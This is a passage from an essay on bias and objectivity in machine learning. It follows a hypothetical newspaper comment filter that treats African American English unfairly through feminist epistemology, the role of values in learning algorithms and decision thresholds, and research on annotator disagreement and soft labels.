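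A community can meet these conditions more or less fully, so objectivity comes in degrees. The newspaper's labelling would become more objective if readers could publicly challenge decisions to hide comments and successful challenges changed the annotators' instructions. But this doesn't much help a lone AAE speaker whose team ignores her. Rolin also reports the objection that racists and sexists, where they are a minority, could demand a hearing in the name of diversity. Longino can answer that they would still have to meet the shared standards, which include fitting the evidence, though hearing them out would take up other people's time.

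### The bias paradox

The philosopher Louise Antony gave the relativism objection its classic form in 1993 and named it the bias paradox. In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) restates it by asking how feminists can object to male partiality if impartiality is itself a bad ideal.

1. Every judgement comes from a partial position.
2. Only a judgement that rests on an impartial standard can show that another judgement is distorted.
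3. So nobody can show that the editor's judgement is distorted when he says that the filter treats AAE speakers fairly.

Antony notes that if neutral objectivity is given up, feminists might still have one complaint against male philosophers, that they failed to admit their views were partial. In the same way, critics could object to an editor who called his filter objective, but they would have no grounds to object to one who admitted that it reflected his own tastes and left it running. This is a problem for anyone whose main advice to developers is to acknowledge their position.

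Heikes (2004), in *The bias paradox*, argues that the problem faces other theories of knowledge as well as feminist ones. Standpoint theory, the family of views to which Harding's belongs, faces a sharper version of it, because its supporters call all knowledge partial and then rank some standpoints above others. Engqvist (2020), in *Bias Paradox*, denies that this is a contradiction. Ashton (2020) argues that situated knowledge does entail relativism, but of an unproblematic kind that still lets feminists achieve their goals. Cormick (2022), in *Can Standpoint Epistemology Avoid Inconsistency, Circularity, and Unnecessariness*, points out that standpoint theorists don't describe themselves as relativists. Part of this dispute is about what "relativism" means. It may be harmless to say that what counts as a good reason depends on people's circumstances, but if no reason is ever better than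 another, criticism of the filter has no force.

The weak point of the paradox is its second premise, which equates "partial" with "distorted". A bus map that leaves out the hills is partial, but it is wrong only if it misplaces something, such as a stop. People can discover that mistake by walking to the stop, without a perfect map. Likewise, to show that one judgement is worse than another, people need evidence on the disputed point that both sides have reason to accept.

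Haraway's reply succeeds against relativism, because claiming that all positions are equal requires a view from nowhere just as much as claiming neutrality does. It is less helpful for choosing between two people who both state their standpoint and answer their critics. Her preference for views from below is a reason to look there for insight, but it can't establish whether a particular view is correct.

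Harding's answer is stronger because she also judges a starting point by what research from it finds. If a study that begins with AAE speakers finds that annotators misread a phrase, the editor can check that finding. Harding also makes a much broader claim, that democratic values have systematically produced less distorted beliefs than other values have. Testing this historical generalisation would mean counting the failures as well as the successes. Rolin cites the philosopher Miriam Solomon's warning that morally bad values sometimes produce good science, and good values bad science.

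Harding considers the simpler position that neutrality should remain the goal and that starting from marginalised lives is a better method of reaching it. She rejects this partly because she thinks it would be odd to use political values to get value-neutral results. It isn't so odd, since a surveyor who takes bearings on a church from two hills gets a location that doesn't depend on either hill. She also objects that every result carries assumptions of its time, which later generations will notice. This is probably true, but a result can still be free of a particular error that somebody has found and corrected.

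All learners need assumptions, and Antony thinks the ones built into human minds also produce prejudice in bad surroundings. For example, people accept the sentence "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. This habit of generalizing from a few cases is often useful, but when people apply it to an unfamiliar religion or ethnic group, they blame the whole group for what a few members did. On her account, a bias is bad when it misleads people in the environment where they use it, and finding that out doesn't require an unbiased mind.

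She also redefines objectivity as having no stake in an inquiry's outcome, which is why tobacco companies shouldn't fund research on smoking. Because few people are free of interests, she wants inquiry to include people with different interests, whereas Longino wants it to include people with different beliefs.

This is the most convincing of the three replies for factual beliefs, but it has two limits. People with no stake in the result can still share a mistake, like the three annotators, and Harding's method is better at catching that. A belief can also be true and still do harm. Antony thinks most women probably do value family over career. But she objects when people use this to explain why elite universities have so few women scientists, because that explanation hides the conditions that force women, but not men, to choose between the two. To call those conditions unjust, she needs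 a norm of justice as well as a theory of knowledge.

According to Rolin, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson connects facts with norms by arguing that facts can support or undermine a value judgement without entailing it. Researchers may let their values guide what they look for, as long as those values don't fix the answer in advance. The philosopher Audrey Yap doubts that this will change many minds, since prejudices often survive contrary evidence. Their persistence makes persuasion difficult, but it doesn't mean they are as well supported as their denials.

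### A dispute about the filter

Suppose a reader who speaks AAE tells the editor that the filter is unfair to people like her, and he replies that it holds everyone to the same standard. They could begin by running the filter on 200 harmless comments in AAE and 200 in mainstream English. Say it hides 40 of the AAE comments (20 per cent) and 4 of the others (2 per cent). If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear less than once in a million such samples. The editor can't dismiss the result as her perspective, because he can repeat the count himself.

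He can fairly ask who decided that the comments were harmless. *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that many limited claims to know better are uncontroversial. Car mechanics, for example, are better placed than car owners to know what is wrong with a car. A fluent speaker of AAE is likewise better placed to know what an AAE phrase means. Her reading can still be checked. If she calls a comment a joke, but other fluent speakers disagree and the person who received it reported it as a threat, she is probably wrong. The newspaper can also ask the commenters what they meant. This fits Haraway's view that researchers who study people avoid gross errors only by treating them as active participants.

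The editor might then suggest that swearing, rather than dialect, explains the gap. To test this, people fluent in both varieties could rewrite the 40 hidden comments in mainstream English, keeping the meaning and the swear words. If the filter then lets 35 of them through, the AAE wording was the main cause, but if it still hides 38, the editor was right. Haraway regards all translation as interpretation, so ideally two people would rewrite each comment independently.

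The two could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether the gap is unfair. The editor may say that some readers don't understand AAE and feel insulted by comments that no AAE speaker would mind. Evidence can test this defence too. If a survey shows that the 40 comments upset hardly anybody, his reason no longer supports hiding them.

But suppose a third of the other readers do find them upsetting. Somebody then has to decide whether their discomfort justifies hiding a harmless conversation, and more counting won't settle that. The reader can still argue with him. She might ask whether he would hide the harmless slang of his own home town if it upset outsiders. If he wouldn't, he isn't holding everybody to one standard. If he would, they have reached a real difference in values, much narrower than their original dispute.

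### How far Haraway supports the claim that bias is permanent

Haraway's essay is good support for the claim that nobody can build a model without a viewpoint. She writes that there is no unmediated photograph, and the same is true of an archive of comments. If bias loosely means having a viewpoint, she would agree that nobody can remove it.

She gives much less support to the claim that nobody can remove social bias. She doesn't discuss whether people can reduce a particular unjust difference to zero, but her defence of better accounts of the world suggests that they can at least find and correct errors. She asks for "enforceable, reliable accounts of things not reducible to power moves", and the reader needs such an account when confronting the editor.

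Waseem and colleagues adopt Haraway's criticism of the "god trick", the pretence of seeing from nowhere, but leave out her matching criticism of relativism. They use "objective" only for positions whose origins are hidden, and conclude that the search for objectivity is redundant. Lim and Pérez-Ortiz also cite Haraway's critique when they call for people to recognise the "inherent subjectivity" of AI systems. Both papers include her attack on false neutrality but omit her defence of objectivity. Yet Waseem and colleagues also want designers to account for whom their models penalise, and designers can't do that without a reliable way to find out who is penalised.

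Her essay suggests how developers should report what they find. A single score presented as a measure of a model's bias for everybody, everywhere, would be a god trick. Developers can instead report that a filter hid 20 per cent of 200 harmless AAE comments from one newspaper, and say who judged them harmless. If a later version hides 2 per cent of the comments in each group, the developers can say they have removed that gap, as long as they also say which readers the test left out.

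## Value judgements inside learning algorithms

Even if the newspaper had perfect data, with a representative archive and labels that the editor and his critics all accept, the filter would still have to learn a rule from those comments. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that this step would depend on moral and political values too. She argues that even a superhuman engineer, free of prejudice and commercial pressure, could not build a value-free algorithm if its results affected people.

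She starts from the claim that data alone never determine a single conclusion, so every learning algorithm needs assumptions. She then argues that nobody can cleanly separate assumptions that help find the truth from assumptions that reflect social values. Finally, she argues that because any prediction may be wrong, somebody has to weigh the harm that mistakes would do.

### Assumptions the data cannot supply

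Eight different rules fitted all the newspaper's labels, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. David Hume described a deeper problem in the eighteenth century. Past cases support a prediction only if the future resembles the past, and anyone who tries to prove that from experience has already assumed it.

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed the qualities scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, simplicity, broad scope and fruitfulness for further research. Philosophers call these epistemic values, because they are supposed to lead towards truth. According to the value-free ideal, scientists may choose their topics for political reasons, but only epistemic values should influence their conclusions. A defender of the ideal would tell the engineer to pick the simplest rule that fits the comments, and would call the result value-free.

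The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seems to make this advice hopeless. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, somebody predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the days before. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. Whatever method the person uses, it makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history, for a total of 12 mistakes in 24 predictions. Expecting tomorrow's oatmeal to taste like today's works no better, on average, than expecting the opposite.

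But this average counts all eight histories equally, which amounts to assuming that earlier breakfasts contain no information about later ones, and that would make learning impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert never justified this assumption, and they keep a weaker result that doesn't need it. Any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. So every such method has an inductive bias, but some may still be much better than others in the actual world.

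In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that the labels of real datasets can be compressed far more than random labels, which means they follow fairly simple patterns. Networks designed for pictures also learned from tables about airline delays and clicks on adverts. A general preference for simple patterns therefore seems to suit very different problems.

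The philosopher Ravit Dotan has used the theorem to argue that choosing a theory requires moral or social values. She reasons that accuracy can't favour one hypothesis over another until somebody makes assumptions, and that other epistemic values, such as simplicity, need a justification that doesn't rely on accuracy, so non-epistemic values are natural candidates to settle the choice. But the theorem shows only that a learner needs an assumption, which can be an ordinary factual belief, such as that a swear word means the same on Tuesday as it did on Monday. That belief could be false, but it doesn't depend on a moral view. Hume's problem doesn't support Dotan's argument either, because if nothing can justify predictions about the future, moral values can't justify them any more than simplicity can.

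### One dose for everybody

Johnson therefore needs her claim, adapted from Helen Longino, that epistemic and social values can't be separated. Kuhn wanted new theories to be consistent with accepted ones. Longino points out that feminists may prefer novelty, because accepted theories have often helped keep women out of sight, while people who are content with the status quo will prefer consistency. Johnson argues that if scientists' politics determine which of these qualities they look for, even the choice of an epistemic value isn't purely epistemic.

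She also argues that a quality such as simplicity can reflect the values of the society that uses it. Her example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. According to Johnson, the trials had not accounted for average differences in how men and women metabolise the drug. A single dose was simple, but it treated men as the standard patient. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous.

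This can happen without ill will. Suppose the right dose is 10 units for men and 5 for women, and a trial includes 80 men and 20 women. Researchers who insist on a single dose and minimise the average squared error will choose 9 units, which is 10 per cent too little for the men and 80 per cent too much for the women.

Yet the single dose is also inaccurate. Its average squared error is 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 4² = 4, while separate doses for men and women would reduce it to zero, so researchers who cared only about the truth would have had a reason to check for a difference. Politics may explain why nobody checked, but the dose was wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on politics, and Johnson's criticism relies on that standard.

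Her argument is stronger where there is little evidence. Many learning algorithms add a penalty for complexity so that they don't memorise chance patterns in the data. Suppose the penalty for each extra rule in the newspaper's filter equals the penalty for 10 errors. A rule that recognises a joking phrase in AAE would correct 8 errors in the archive of 10,000 comments, so the algorithm leaves it out. If AAE speakers wrote half the comments instead of 5 per cent, the same rule would correct 80 errors and the algorithm would keep it. The archive is perfectly representative in both cases, but the preference for simplicity still works against the smaller group.

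The penalty does have an epistemic purpose, since a pattern in eight comments could be a coincidence. With ten times as many comments and the same penalty, the filter would learn the phrase. Without that extra data, somebody has to decide how much evidence to require before making an exception, and AAE speakers suffer most of the harm if the requirement is too high.

### Reading handwritten digits

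Tom Sterkenburg replied to Johnson and Dotan in *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025). He argues that parts of the argument from underdetermination to values are too quick, and that the argument obscures the ordinary reasons engineers give for their designs, though he doesn't defend the value-free ideal.

He first asks what it means to call an algorithm value-laden. If it means only that values helped to cause it, the claim is trivial, because somebody always thought the project was worth starting. He looks instead at engineers' reasons, and distinguishes the reasons that motivate people from the reasons that justify what they do. A politician who owns nursing homes may vote for better care for the elderly because he will make money, although the need for care would justify the same vote. Similarly, an engineer might choose a simple model out of habit when there is also a good argument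 for it.

A basic learning rule takes a set of permitted classifiers and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Mathematicians have proved that if the set is limited enough, and the examples are numerous and come independently from one unchanging source, the chosen classifier will very probably do almost as well on new examples as the best one in the set. An engineer in any society can rely on that proof when its conditions hold, but theorists assume independent examples partly because it makes the mathematics easier. Comments on a news site, for example, don't meet the conditions exactly, because slang changes and people copy one another.

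Sterkenburg's main case is a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They trained it on zip codes from letters that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Each image was a grid of 16 by 16 grey pixels with a label from 0 to 9. There are an enormous number of possible rules for sorting such images, so the designers built in what they knew about shapes. A detector that finds a useful stroke in one corner will probably be useful in another, and a 4 is still a 4 if it moves slightly to the left. They therefore used a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image. These assumptions are claims about handwriting, and they settle much of what the data leave open about which rule to choose.

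Other choices had no such basis. The designers wanted few misread digits, but a plain count of mistakes gives the training method no slope to follow, so they minimised the squared differences between the network's outputs and the right answers. They also had to pick random starting values for the network's connections and a mathematical function for its units. Several options would have worked, and the designers chose between them partly for convenience. Sterkenburg concludes that engineers always make some judgements that aren't purely epistemic when they turn a theoretical reason into a working program. He leaves open whether convenience is one of the social and ethical values Johnson has in mind.

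It is hard to see how choosing random starting values could involve a value judgement here, since no social group gains from one set of them. The choice of loss function comes closer to being a value judgement. Squared error gives every misread digit the same weight, yet a mistake in the first digit of a zip code can send a letter across the country, while a mistake in the last may send it to the next town. Sterkenburg admits that nobody can neatly separate designing the algorithm from deciding what problem it should solve, and choosing the loss is part of both.

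### How sure is sure enough

Sterkenburg notes that philosophers generally consider one of Johnson's arguments the strongest, but does not discuss it. The argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of error in any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that because no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist has to decide when the evidence is good enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Johnson gives the example of buckles, where a mistake matters more for seat belts than for trousers. She also describes a program that recognises human shapes. Being right 75 per cent of the time is tolerable if the program turns on the lights in an office, but would be appalling in a self-driving car.

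For the newspaper's filter the argument can be made exact. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is abusive, c_FP the cost of a wrongful removal (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of missing an abusive comment (a false negative). Removing the comment has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP, and leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. Removal is better when it costs less, which happens when

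*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

This is the threshold *c*/(1 + *c*) from the newspaper's first design, where *c* is the ratio of the two costs. The following example applies it to a comment with a score of 0.6, assuming the score is accurate.

| Cost of a wrongful removal : cost of a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of removing | Expected cost of leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 0.75 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | stays |
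| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | goes |
| 1 : 3 | 0.25 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | goes |

Two editors could agree on every fact about the comment, including its score, and still treat it differently. In the top row, the comment stays up even though it is probably abusive. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes the reverse case, in which a bank sensibly refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate because approving a fraudulent one would cost so much.

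An engineer who keeps the default settings is still choosing how to weigh different kinds of error. Elkan points out that standard algorithms aim for the highest accuracy and so use a threshold of 0.5 without stating it. Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about medical software, where missing a disease and raising a false alarm are rarely equally bad.

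In December 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was removing millions of posts a day, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The company then raised the thresholds of some automated systems and switched off others that made too many errors, and its mistakes in the United States fell by half. Over the same period, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09 per cent, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the thresholds.

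By the middle of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the share of correct removals at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram. Those figures can't show whether the thresholds are right, because they leave out everything the systems missed. A filter could score 100 per cent by removing only the most obvious violations.

Brown reports in *For Values in Science* (2024) that almost all philosophers who specialise in the subject consider value-free science untenable, though new defences of it keep appearing. The argument about thresholds shows why decisions cannot be value-free, but a decision can rest on a value judgement without wronging anybody.

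### Probabilities without decisions

According to Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, in 1956 Richard Jeffrey proposed a way to escape Rudner's argument. He held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decisions to others. A filter built this way would give the comment its 0.6 and leave the decision about it to someone else.

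Johnson considers this the best remaining defence of the value-free ideal. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who announces a probability also accepts a hypothesis, that the probability has this value. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence isn't an act, so there is no decision to get wrong. Critics reply that real scientists don't calculate their confidence as the theory requires. Johnson grants that a computer might come closer, and supposes for the sake of argument that updating probabilities is value-free.

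The updating itself is arithmetic. Say 20 per cent of comments on the site are abusive, and a certain phrase appears in 30 per cent of abusive comments and 5 per cent of harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that a comment with the phrase is abusive is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.6.

If only 10 per cent of comments are abusive, the answer is 0.4. Everybody who accepts the inputs has to accept the output, whatever their politics. The newspaper can estimate all three inputs by counting, given the labels that everyone in this example accepts. In a large model nobody can count everything, and designers often pick standard starting assumptions because these make the calculation manageable.

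Johnson replies that the escape helps very few programs, since most of them classify things and act on the result. This is true of the comment filter. But it is an odd reply to her own question, which was about the inference itself, because a value-free inference could be part of a value-laden system. She also observes that people may treat a score as a verdict, as judges seem to do with scores that predict reoffending. A moderator who removes every comment scoring above 0.5 without thinking has adopted a threshold that nobody chose.

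A more technical difficulty arises in training. A program that learns probabilities needs a formula for penalising wrong ones, and several formulas are "proper", meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the program gives the true probability. One is the log score, the loss in the newspaper's first design. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Flores and colleagues use an older theorem that every proper score is a weighted sum of the costs of wrong decisions at all possible thresholds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weights. The Brier score weights every threshold *c* equally, while the log score weights it by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so errors at a threshold of 0.01 count about 25 times as much as errors at 0.5.

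Suppose the site has two equally common kinds of comment, one abusive half the time and the other abusive 1 per cent of the time. Filter A gives the first kind a score of 0.65 and gets the second exactly right. Filter B gets the first exactly right and gives the second a score of 0.10. On the comments it gets wrong, each filter has this much avoidable penalty:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
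| Brier score | 0.0225 | 0.0081 |
| Log score | 0.047 | 0.071 |

The Brier score ranks B higher, and the log score ranks A higher. An engineer who chooses between them also sets how much errors at different thresholds matter, even without mentioning a threshold. If a filter could learn the true probabilities, both scores would rank it first and the choice would make no difference. Real filters don't learn them exactly, so the choice can matter, though an engineer may make it for mathematical convenience and have no view about who gets hurt.

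Johnson argues that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so if algorithms can't be value-free, nobody can object to designers who openly build in a setting for ethical judgement. This is a good defence of such settings, but a weaker argument against limiting the role of values elsewhere, since people can often reduce what they can't eliminate.

Elkan's advice for engineers suggests how far value judgements can be separated from learning. He recommends training on the data as they are, then basing each decision on the estimated probabilities and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. With a filter built this way, a new editor who cares more about abuse can lower the threshold for hiding comments from 0.75 to 0.25 without retraining the model, and readers can see what has changed. But Flores and colleagues note that a model can support good decisions at one threshold while its probabilities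 are wrong everywhere else. If the engineers had checked the filter only around 0.75, comments with a score of 0.25 might actually be abusive one time in ten, and the new editor would hide far more harmless comments than she meant to.

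## Labels when annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree about which comments on newspaper articles are abusive, and developers usually settle the matter by majority vote. If two of three annotators call a comment abusive, the developers record it as abusive and discard the third annotator's label.

How much they lose depends on why the third annotator disagreed. She may have misread the comment or clicked the wrong button. The instructions may have been so vague that the annotators were answering different questions. Or she may have understood everything and reached a different judgement that she could defend. Voting works well for removing occasional mistakes, but vague instructions need rewriting. If both judgements are defensible, developers who use the majority vote are choosing whose judgement the filter will learn, perhaps without noticing. Some researchers therefore practise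 perspectivism, which means keeping annotators' differing judgements instead of merging them into one label.

### Telling the causes apart

One way to find the cause of disagreement is to go through the labels by hand. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, for a task with little political content. Crowd workers had read pairs of sentences and picked a linking phrase, such as "because", to show how the second sentence related to the first. The researchers examined 100 pairs that the same three workers had labelled, and sorted the 300 labels as follows.

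| Type of label | Share |
|---|---|
| Matched at least one other worker's | 35% |
| Differed because the text allows several readings | 31% |
| Differed because the sentences were hard to follow | 10% |
| Differed because some workers noticed a subtle cue and others didn't | 5% |
| Mistake | 11% |
| Differed because of how the task was designed | 8% |

In one ambiguous pair, a man lowers a window and heavy rain is falling. One worker thought he lowered it despite the rain, and another thought the two things simply happened at the same time. Only about one in six of the labels that matched nobody else's were mistakes. That figure depends on the researchers' own reading, because they counted a label as a mistake when they could find no justification for it. They admit that the line between a mistake and an interpretation may blur when a text is very ambiguous.

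One way to test for mistakes is to ask annotators the same question twice. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. If people contradict themselves that often, some of the disagreement between annotators can't reflect settled views.

Dawid and Skene published a statistical method in 1979 that needs no repeat questions. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody can see directly. A program can start with the majority vote, give less weight to annotators who often disagree with it, and work out the labels again, then repeat the process with the new labels until they stop changing. This is sensible when there is an answer to check, such as whether a parliament passed a bill. But the program can't distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one with an unusual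 view, and may give both little weight.

Vague instructions produce a different pattern, in which the same questions divide annotators again and again. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, studied a task in which experts sorted sentences from commercial documents by the kind of benefit they promised. Experts had broken the categories into nine yes-or-no questions, and the researchers had five language models answer each one for 4,699 sentences. The models split three to two on 38 per cent of the sentences that at least one of them had marked as expressing a mandatory requirement. For a question about perceived quality, the figure was 23 per cent. "Mandatory" can mean required by law, by a contract or for practical reasons, and annotators had to guess which.

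Overlapping categories also caused problems. Of the sentences that fitted any category, 45 per cent fitted at least two, although the original task allowed only one. Two annotators could therefore agree about everything a sentence claimed and still choose different labels. Five human experts labelled 389 of the sentences and disagreed most at the boundary where the models had found the most overlap. Rair and colleagues' method identifies the questions people disagree on, but it can't show whether better wording would lead them to agree, which would require rewriting the questions and asking them again.

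Annotators would still disagree about some comments however the instructions were written. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of disagreement. A comment is ambiguous when readers lack information they need. "I will take this bitch out" might be a threat against a woman or a plan to walk a dog, and the rest of the conversation would probably settle it. "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether an age group can be a target of hate speech. Khurana and colleagues call this second kind polyphony, and after checking the experiments in 64 papers they concluded that researchers still rarely study the difference. The newspaper could resolve many ambiguous cases by showing annotators the whole thread, but more context would not settle whether an age group can be a target of hate speech.

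Annotators can disagree about a single comment for several reasons at once. Three annotators who split over a reclaimed slur might not have the rest of the thread, might have no rule about reclaimed slurs, and might also disagree about whether outsiders should ever see one. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) describes a continuum between disagreement that better design can remove and disagreement that it can't.

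### What annotators made of African American English

The best-known evidence that labels reflect annotators' viewpoints comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which gave examples from Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, Alphabet. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 per cent and the African American English (AAE) equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", at 95 per cent, although AAE speakers don't consider the second sentence toxic. Perspective's developers had trained it on labels from crowd workers who saw only the text.

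Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used a program to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE). Workers more often labelled tweets with higher estimates as offensive in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and as abusive in the second (0.35).

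They then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46 per cent of inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9 per cent of inoffensive tweets in "white-aligned" English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for AAE, at 94.3 per cent against 87.5. Both results can hold only if workers had labelled at least 87 per cent of the AAE test tweets offensive, so that mistakes on the few inoffensive ones barely affected overall accuracy. The first collection came from a Twitter search for terms in a hate-speech database, so it was not a typical sample of AAE.

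On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, both classifiers labelled tweets in AAE offensive or abusive about twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. The widely quoted figure "up to two times more likely" therefore refers to labels from models trained on people's judgements, not to the judgements themselves. When Sap and colleagues compared Twitter users who had stated their race, the first classifier's ratio was 1.5. They acknowledge that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

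Their experiment with annotators, described by Blodgett and colleagues, avoids that assumption because different groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets. One group received no extra information, another learned each tweet's likely dialect, and a third had to consider the author's likely race. These are the shares of ratings in which workers called an AAE tweet offensive.

| Information for workers | Could offend someone | Offends me |
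|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Knowing the dialect clearly changed what workers thought might offend somebody. It had a smaller effect on whether they took offence themselves, which was not statistically significant. Only the prompt about race significantly changed that answer. Perhaps the workers, three-quarters of whom were white, now understood the tweets better. Sap and colleagues also consider that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that such prompts can sometimes strengthen annotators' biases instead of reducing them. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about a speaker. The researchers would have had to compare the new labels with fluent speakers' readings to show that they were more accurate.

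In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found the same pattern in all five. Even a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in Black-aligned English as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in white-aligned English.

### Beliefs and identities

These studies showed bias in the labels but not which annotators produced it. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five merely contained swearing. The participants also filled in questionnaires, including one on racist beliefs, which the researchers defined as denying racial inequality or resenting racial minorities.

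People who scored higher on that scale were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as racist. The correlation was −0.574. Squaring it gives 0.33, so differences on the scale account for about a third of the variation in those ratings. This is partly because the two measures nearly overlap by definition. One of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", which is almost what the scale measures, and people who believe that are unlikely to call it racist. But this also explains how a belief gets into the training data, since the majority label will reflect a belief that most annotators share.

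The same study found much less about AAE than its abstract suggests. Participants' scores for racist beliefs correlated at only 0.089 with rating the AAE posts as racist, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found those posts, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The study used only five such posts, none containing swearing, so it could easily have missed a difference.

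A second study used fewer annotators (173) and more posts (571). Annotators with higher racist-belief scores again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, though the link was weaker. Conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators.

Later research has made simple claims about how annotators' identity affects their labels harder to defend. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three groups of American raters label the same 25,500 news comments. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and the third as neither. The odds that the third group would call a comment toxic were 0.986 times those of the African American group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The third group was less likely than the African American group to see threats, but slightly more likely to see insults.

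These averages hide disagreements that ran in both directions. On a four-point toxicity scale, the African American group's average differed from the third group's by at least a point for 12 per cent of comments. Of those comments, 71 per cent mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the two averages were equal. Each average came from only five ratings, so chance would produce some large gaps. But all the raters had passed a screening test marked against the researchers' answers, which may have removed people with unusual views.

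Xu and Jurgens also report mixed findings. In less charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are, demographic traits don't consistently explain annotators' choices, and giving a model those traits may improve its predictions only slightly. They also cite a finding that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. Sirotkina collected about 82,000 ratings of political images from 5,575 American adults and found that the most important social division varied from image to image.

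So the claim that developers' choices express somebody's position is well supported for labels on charged subjects, if "position" includes political and moral beliefs. Race or sex alone is a poor predictor of how someone will label a particular comment. A newspaper that hires two Black annotators would be wrong to assume it now has "the Black perspective."

### When the same people always lose the vote

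Even so, members of a group can sometimes recognise an insult that most outsiders miss. Suppose three of the newspaper's ten annotators belong to a group targeted by a coded insult. On every comment containing the insult, those three choose "abusive" and the other seven choose "not abusive".

The majority label is always "not abusive", which matches 70 per cent of all the judgements but none of the three members'. A filter that learned these labels perfectly would score 100 per cent on a test that used majority labels, even though the people the comments insult would disagree with every one of its decisions.

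Now suppose the comments still split seven to three, but the three dissenters change from comment to comment, so that everybody dissents equally often. The majority label again agrees with 70 per cent of judgements, but now it also agrees with each annotator 70 per cent of the time. Someone who has only the vote counts can't tell this case from the first.

Dawid and Skene's method does distinguish them, but in the first case it can make things worse. If the program starts from the majority vote, it treats the three members as wrong every time. It assumes there is one true label and cannot allow for the possibility that the seven might have missed something.

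### Ways to keep the minority's answers

The simplest alternative is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer. Each comment in the example gets 0.3 for "abusive" instead of 0. If *p* is the filter's score, the loss from the newspaper's first design becomes

loss = −[0.3 log *p* + 0.7 log(1 − *p*)].

The slope of the loss is −0.3/*p* + 0.7/(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* = 0.3, so training pushes the score towards 0.3, the real share of votes. Sirotkina notes that this requires changing one line of code in standard software. In Yung and colleagues' experiments, a model trained this way predicted the spread of votes much better than one trained on majority labels.

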